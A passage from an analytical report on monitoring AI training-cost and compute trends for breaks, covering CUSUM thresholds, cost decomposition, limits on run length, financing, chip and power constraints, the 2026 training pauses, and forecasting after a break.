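SAS, the statistical software company, lists three ways to design a CUSUM chart: from average run lengths, from error probabilities, or from costs. The approach based on costs needs three estimates, which are the cost of a false alarm, the cost of each year's delay in noticing a real break, and how often breaks occur. The expected cost per year is then

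cost of a false alarm / years between false alarms + breaks per year × cost of a year's delay × average delay in years

Bourazas gives Siegmund's approximation for the average number of observations between false alarms:

(exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²)

Replacing k with k minus the size of the shift gives the average delay. For example, suppose a false alarm leads a power planner to cancel orders at a cost of $100 million, each year of missing a real slowdown wastes $60 million, and a slowdown that halves the level of demand happens every five years. With five observations a year, k = 0.5 and a halving equal to one unit of scatter, the results are:

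| Threshold h | Years between false alarms | Average delay (years) | Expected cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | 10 | 1.0 | 21.6 |
| 2.85 | 20 | 1.2 | 19.6 |
| 3.50 | 40 | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| 4.39 | 100 | 1.8 | 22.9 |

The cheapest of these thresholds is 2.85, but 3.50 costs only $0.5 million a year more, so rough estimates of the inputs are good enough. The lowest threshold would be cheapest if a false alarm cost $10 million instead, and the highest would be cheapest if it cost $500 million. With a threshold of 2.85, about four in five alarms would be real if a break came every five years, but only about half would be real if one came every twenty years.

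Speedups and slowdowns can have different thresholds. A safety team that fears being unprepared for faster growth might use 2.23 for speedups, which gives a false alarm every 10 years, and 3.50 for slowdowns, which gives one every 40 years. The rates add up, so the two charts together would give a false alarm every eight years (1/10 + 1/40 = 1/8).

Monitoring more series produces more false alarms. Watching five independent costs in both directions takes ten charts. If each chart gives a false alarm every 20 years, the analyst will see one every two years. To get back to one every 20 years overall, each chart needs a threshold of 5.07, which raises the average delay in detecting a halving from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

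Setting two thresholds on the same chart avoids some of this trade-off. If the total crossed the lower one, the planner would do a quick check of the newest data and estimates, and would cancel orders only if the total crossed the higher one.

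## Finding the cause of a break and forecasting after it

After an alarm, a planner knows that costs have probably left their old trend, but not whether they will return to it, which depends on the cause of the break. The quickest way to narrow down the possible causes is to split the cost into factors and check which of them changed.

### Splitting cost growth into its parts

The cost of a training run is its compute divided by price-performance, so

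cost growth = compute growth / price-performance growth

Epoch AI's current rates give 5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4× a year, close to its direct estimate of 3.5× even though the periods differ. Compute can grow because developers use more chips, run them for longer, buy faster ones or get more out of each. Epoch AI measured most of these components for the top ten models since 2018:

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
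|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× |

On a log scale, extra chips account for roughly 40% of this growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%.

The rates multiply to 3.6×, but total compute grew 4.2× a year in the same data. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data rather than to better utilization, which rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with an estimate. The number of chips is known for some models and the run length for others. Among models with all three figures, the product of those figures grew 4.3× a year. An analyst tracing a break should therefore compare models with complete data, because a change in what developers disclose could otherwise look like a change in utilization.

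Even an old break can lack a firm explanation. Epoch AI suggests that compute growth slowed around 2018 because runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, but isn't confident in this. Its trends for the components of compute growth begin at about the time of the slowdown, so they can't show which component slowed.

### One slowdown with two possible causes

Suppose the largest run of year 0 uses 5×10^26 FLOP and costs $500 million. Costs have been growing 3.4× a year, but the largest run of year 1 costs only $1.2 billion, a rise of 2.4×. The table compares two causes that would produce exactly this cost:

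| | Runs stop getting longer | Buyers switch to a new chip generation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth in year 1 | 3.6× | 5× |
| Price-performance growth in year 1 | 1.49× | 2.09× |
| Cost in year 1 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Dollars per 10^18 FLOP in year 1 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Cost growth afterwards | 2.4× | 3.4× |
| Cost in year 3 | $6.9 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Compute in year 3 | 2.3×10^28 FLOP | 6.3×10^28 FLOP |

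Slower cost growth will last if training runs have reached their maximum useful length. If the cause is a switch to new chips, cost growth will return to its old rate after the switch, and may exceed it for a while. By the end of the switch to Blackwell, price-performance was growing only about 10% a year. At that rate, 5× annual growth in compute would raise costs 4.5× a year.

The two forecasts for year 3 differ by a factor of two, and no test on the cost series alone could show which is right. The dollars per FLOP differ by a factor of 1.4, which is too little to distinguish the two cases using one model, given the errors in these estimates. The length of the training run and the type of chip are better evidence, and outsiders can sometimes learn both.

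### A limit on the length of runs

Longer runs have a natural limit because chips and algorithms keep improving. A developer that starts early has more time to train, while one that starts late has better tools. If the two kinds of progress together have a growth rate of g per year, in natural logarithms, a run of length L that must finish on a given date achieves effective compute proportional to

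L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The result depends most on the rate for algorithms. The best length would be about 12 months at 2× a year and under 6 months at 6×.

If training runs keep getting 1.4× longer each year, they will reach this limit around May 2027. If developers ignored the limit, runs would last a full year by about mid-2028. The limit would fall to about four and a half months if it also accounted for training budgets growing 3.5× a year, but Epoch AI thinks budget growth matters less now because developers can add new chips in the middle of a run.

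If a developer made up for the lost growth with more chips, the amortized cost would stay on trend, because the run would still use the same number of chip-hours. But the developer would need 1.4 times as many chips as on the old path after one year and 2.7 times as many after three, which would take more money upfront and more electricity.

### Whether the money will run out

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will pay for one step, wait to see the returns, then decide on the next. Each step also takes longer to build. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and a data center costing billions takes one to three years. A developer spending around $300 billion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

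Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though later in the same article it gives eight months and considers four months plausible. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2× a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. Epoch AI calculates that this growth rate would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The delay is sensitive to how the extra time adds up. If each tenfold step took one year longer, growth would slow to 1.8× a year and the cluster would arrive in late 2032.

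OpenAI's spending shows no sign of this slowdown yet, as the company planned to roughly triple it in 2026. This is consistent with the argument, because Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years as developers devoted more of their compute to training.

Lenders so far seem willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for Google's TPUs, and Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of it. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without this protection, but at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The rate is higher partly because these lenders get repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing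 is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Revenue growth also supports this, since the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

The Information calls capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck, and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The claim introduces a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies. These companies may well struggle to borrow on the terms Anthropic gets with backing from Broadcom and Google, so the two views are compatible.

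Growth at today's rates looks very unlikely to last past 2029 or so, unless AI speeds up the whole economy, because the spending required would become too large. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, Epoch AI calculates that they will use about 80% within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5× a year, the current rate for chip sales, they will reach that share in three. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. To keep supply growing 4× a year, buyers would have to spend 4 / 1.49 = 2.7 times as much each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, or about 1% of world output, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029. But a limit expected around 2029 is a poor reason to interpret data from 2026 as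 showing a slowdown.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examines whether training compute can keep growing about 4× a year, given the limits set by electricity, chip production, training data and the unavoidable delays within a training computation. It concludes that training runs of 2×10^29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030.

This projection is weaker support for the current trend than it sounds, because it could come true even if growth slowed substantially. Starting from Grok 4, compute would have to grow 3.8× a year to reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the start of 2030, but only 3.0× a year to reach it by the end of that year. At 5× a year, a run would reach that size in spring 2029. Epoch AI still writes on its dashboard that its trends "appear set to continue through 2030", which is hard to reconcile with its own argument about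 the limits of chip production.

Forecasters disagree about which shortage would come first. The Decoder reports that the 2024 study found power and chip production to be the biggest obstacles, and that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit chip production. *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, a PYMNTS article on a later Epoch AI paper, reports that companies can probably get the chips and capital they need but may run short of power. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the worst shortage to be in memory. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his interview, quotes him as saying that scaling power in the US "will not be a problem".

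Rental prices can help show whether supply or demand is limiting growth in training compute. When growth slows, rents rise if developers want more compute than suppliers can deliver, and fall if developers or their investors lose interest. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that prices per GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an analysis in which demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. A slowdown in training compute in 2026 would therefore be more likely to come from tight supply than from weak demand.

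A developer would run short of electricity at a single site before it ran short across several. The Decoder gives a range of 1 to 5 gigawatts for a training run with a local power supply in 2030, and 2 to 45 gigawatts for one spread over several regions. Most of Epoch AI's range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs that year would therefore require several sites. A developer short of power could also divert it to training from other work. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's power demand. Giving all of it to training would triple the power available for training, enough for about a year and a half of growth at 2.0× a year, but a developer could do this only once.

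Construction plans already imply a slowdown in the growth of the largest data center's computing capacity, but most of it should be temporary. The current record holder is Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's list of planned sites, the next to beat it is Goodnight, a Google DeepMind site that should reach 2.0 million in October 2027. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 3.9 million by the end of September 2027, or 2.6 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Two more sites should raise the record to 3.7 million by January 2028, which would narrow the shortfall to a factor of 1.4. A test for breaks in this series is therefore likely to raise an alarm in 2027, but the alarm would indicate a lasting change only if those sites are also late or smaller than planned.

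### The training pauses of 2026

Some possible causes of a break, such as training pauses, have known dates. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced another pause, with no end date.

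Because an analyst knows these dates in advance, they can test for a shift at each one without the penalty for searching. But the shift would be tiny. On a trend of 5× a year, a delay of two weeks lowers the level by

1 − 5^(−14/365) = 6%

The pause would shift later models off the old trend by 0.027 orders of magnitude, while individual models scatter around the trend by about 0.3. Even if the old trend were known exactly, an analyst would need about 980 models released after the pause to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. At five frontier models a year, that would take nearly two centuries. For an analyst to detect a shift from the first year's five models, the pause would have to delay all of them by about six and a half months.

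Short pauses can explain only small shortfalls from the trend. A model with half the compute that the trend predicts is 5.2 months behind, so a two-week pause can't explain the gap. The late-September pause could matter more if it lasts, since each month of delay lowers compute by about 13% relative to the trend.

A pause may also leave training compute on its earlier trend, because new chips keep arriving while training is stopped and the developer can use them to catch up with a larger next run. The effect of a short pause will show up in release dates and developers' statements much sooner than in a trend line.

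### Forecasting with little data since the break

An analyst who suspects a break has to decide how much weight to give the older data. A trend line fitted only to data from after the break avoids bias from the old trend, but it is very uncertain when there are only a few points. A line fitted to all the data is less uncertain, but its slope may be wrong.

The chip sales data allow a test with a known outcome. Suppose an analyst in late 2024 believed that growth had changed at the start of that year, and wanted to forecast combined sales of Nvidia and Google chips a year ahead. Using quarterly figures from the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data, the options are:

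| Method | Growth per year | Forecast for 2025 Q3 (H100-equivalents) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten quarters from 2022 Q2 | 3.9× | 4.7 million | 49% too high |
| Only the three quarters of 2024 | 2.1× | 2.2 million | 32% too low |
| Equal mix of the two, on a log scale | 2.9× | 3.2 million | 1% too high |

The longer series includes the surge of 2023, and the shorter one covers only quarters before Blackwell arrived. The mix did so well partly by luck, because the two errors were in opposite directions and about equally large. The analyst in the example also has revised figures and a break date that nobody could have been sure of in 2024.

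The best mix depends on how uncertain each forecast is. With the same scatter around each line, the standard formula makes the three-quarter forecast about 3.6 times as uncertain as the ten-quarter one. If v₁ is the variance of the forecast from all the data, b its bias, and v₂ the variance of the forecast from recent data, the weight on the recent forecast should be roughly

(b² + v₁) / (b² + v₁ + v₂)

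This treats the two errors as independent, although the forecasts share three quarters of data. If the scatter is 0.083 OOM and the old data bias the forecast by an assumed factor of two, the weight is 0.52. The analyst can't measure the bias without knowing the new trend, so the weight is always partly a guess.

A simpler case shows when a break is too small to matter. In *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026), the mean of a series changes halfway through 500 observations. The average of all 500 is then wrong by about half the change, while the average of the last 250 is unbiased but noisier. With n observations on each side, using all of them gives the smaller expected squared error if

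change < scatter × √(2/n)

With five models on each side and a scatter of 0.3 OOM, it's better to ignore the break unless the level has shifted by more than 0.19 OOM, a factor of about 1.5.

The analyst can also include a few observations from before the break. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) gives an error bound in which the squared bias is proportional to (1 − d/s)², where s is the number of observations used and d is the number since the break. With ten observations since the break, including one older observation adds a squared bias of less than 1% of the squared size of the break, but lowers the variance term by 9%. That is worthwhile unless the break is larger than the scatter, so placing the break one observation too early usually does little harm.

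The best weights for past observations depend on whether the trend changed suddenly or gradually. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) describes work by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, who found that after a sudden break, all observations from before the break should get one weight and all those from after it another. If the trend changes gradually, the weights should fade steadily with age. No method for choosing weights seems fully satisfactory, because forecasters rarely know the date and size of a break. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point when there is too little history to estimate better ones. In simulations with a break, *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) found that a simple average of forecasts beat three standard methods that set the weights using all past data. Two of those methods were more robust than the average when they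 used only the latest 20 or 40 observations, but a series on frontier models would take years to provide that many.

An analyst who knows the cause of a break can adjust the component that changed and keep using the long record for the others. Suppose that by 2028 training runs have stopped getting longer, and only three frontier models have come out since, too few to fit a useful trend. The analyst can divide the old growth rate of 5× a year by 1.4, the yearly growth in run length, to get 3.6× a year. But if developers have replaced longer runs with more chips, growth is still 5× a year, and the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.7 after three years. An analyst who considers the two cases equally likely could use the midpoint on a log scale, about 4.2× a year, which would be off by a factor of about 1.7 after three years in either case.
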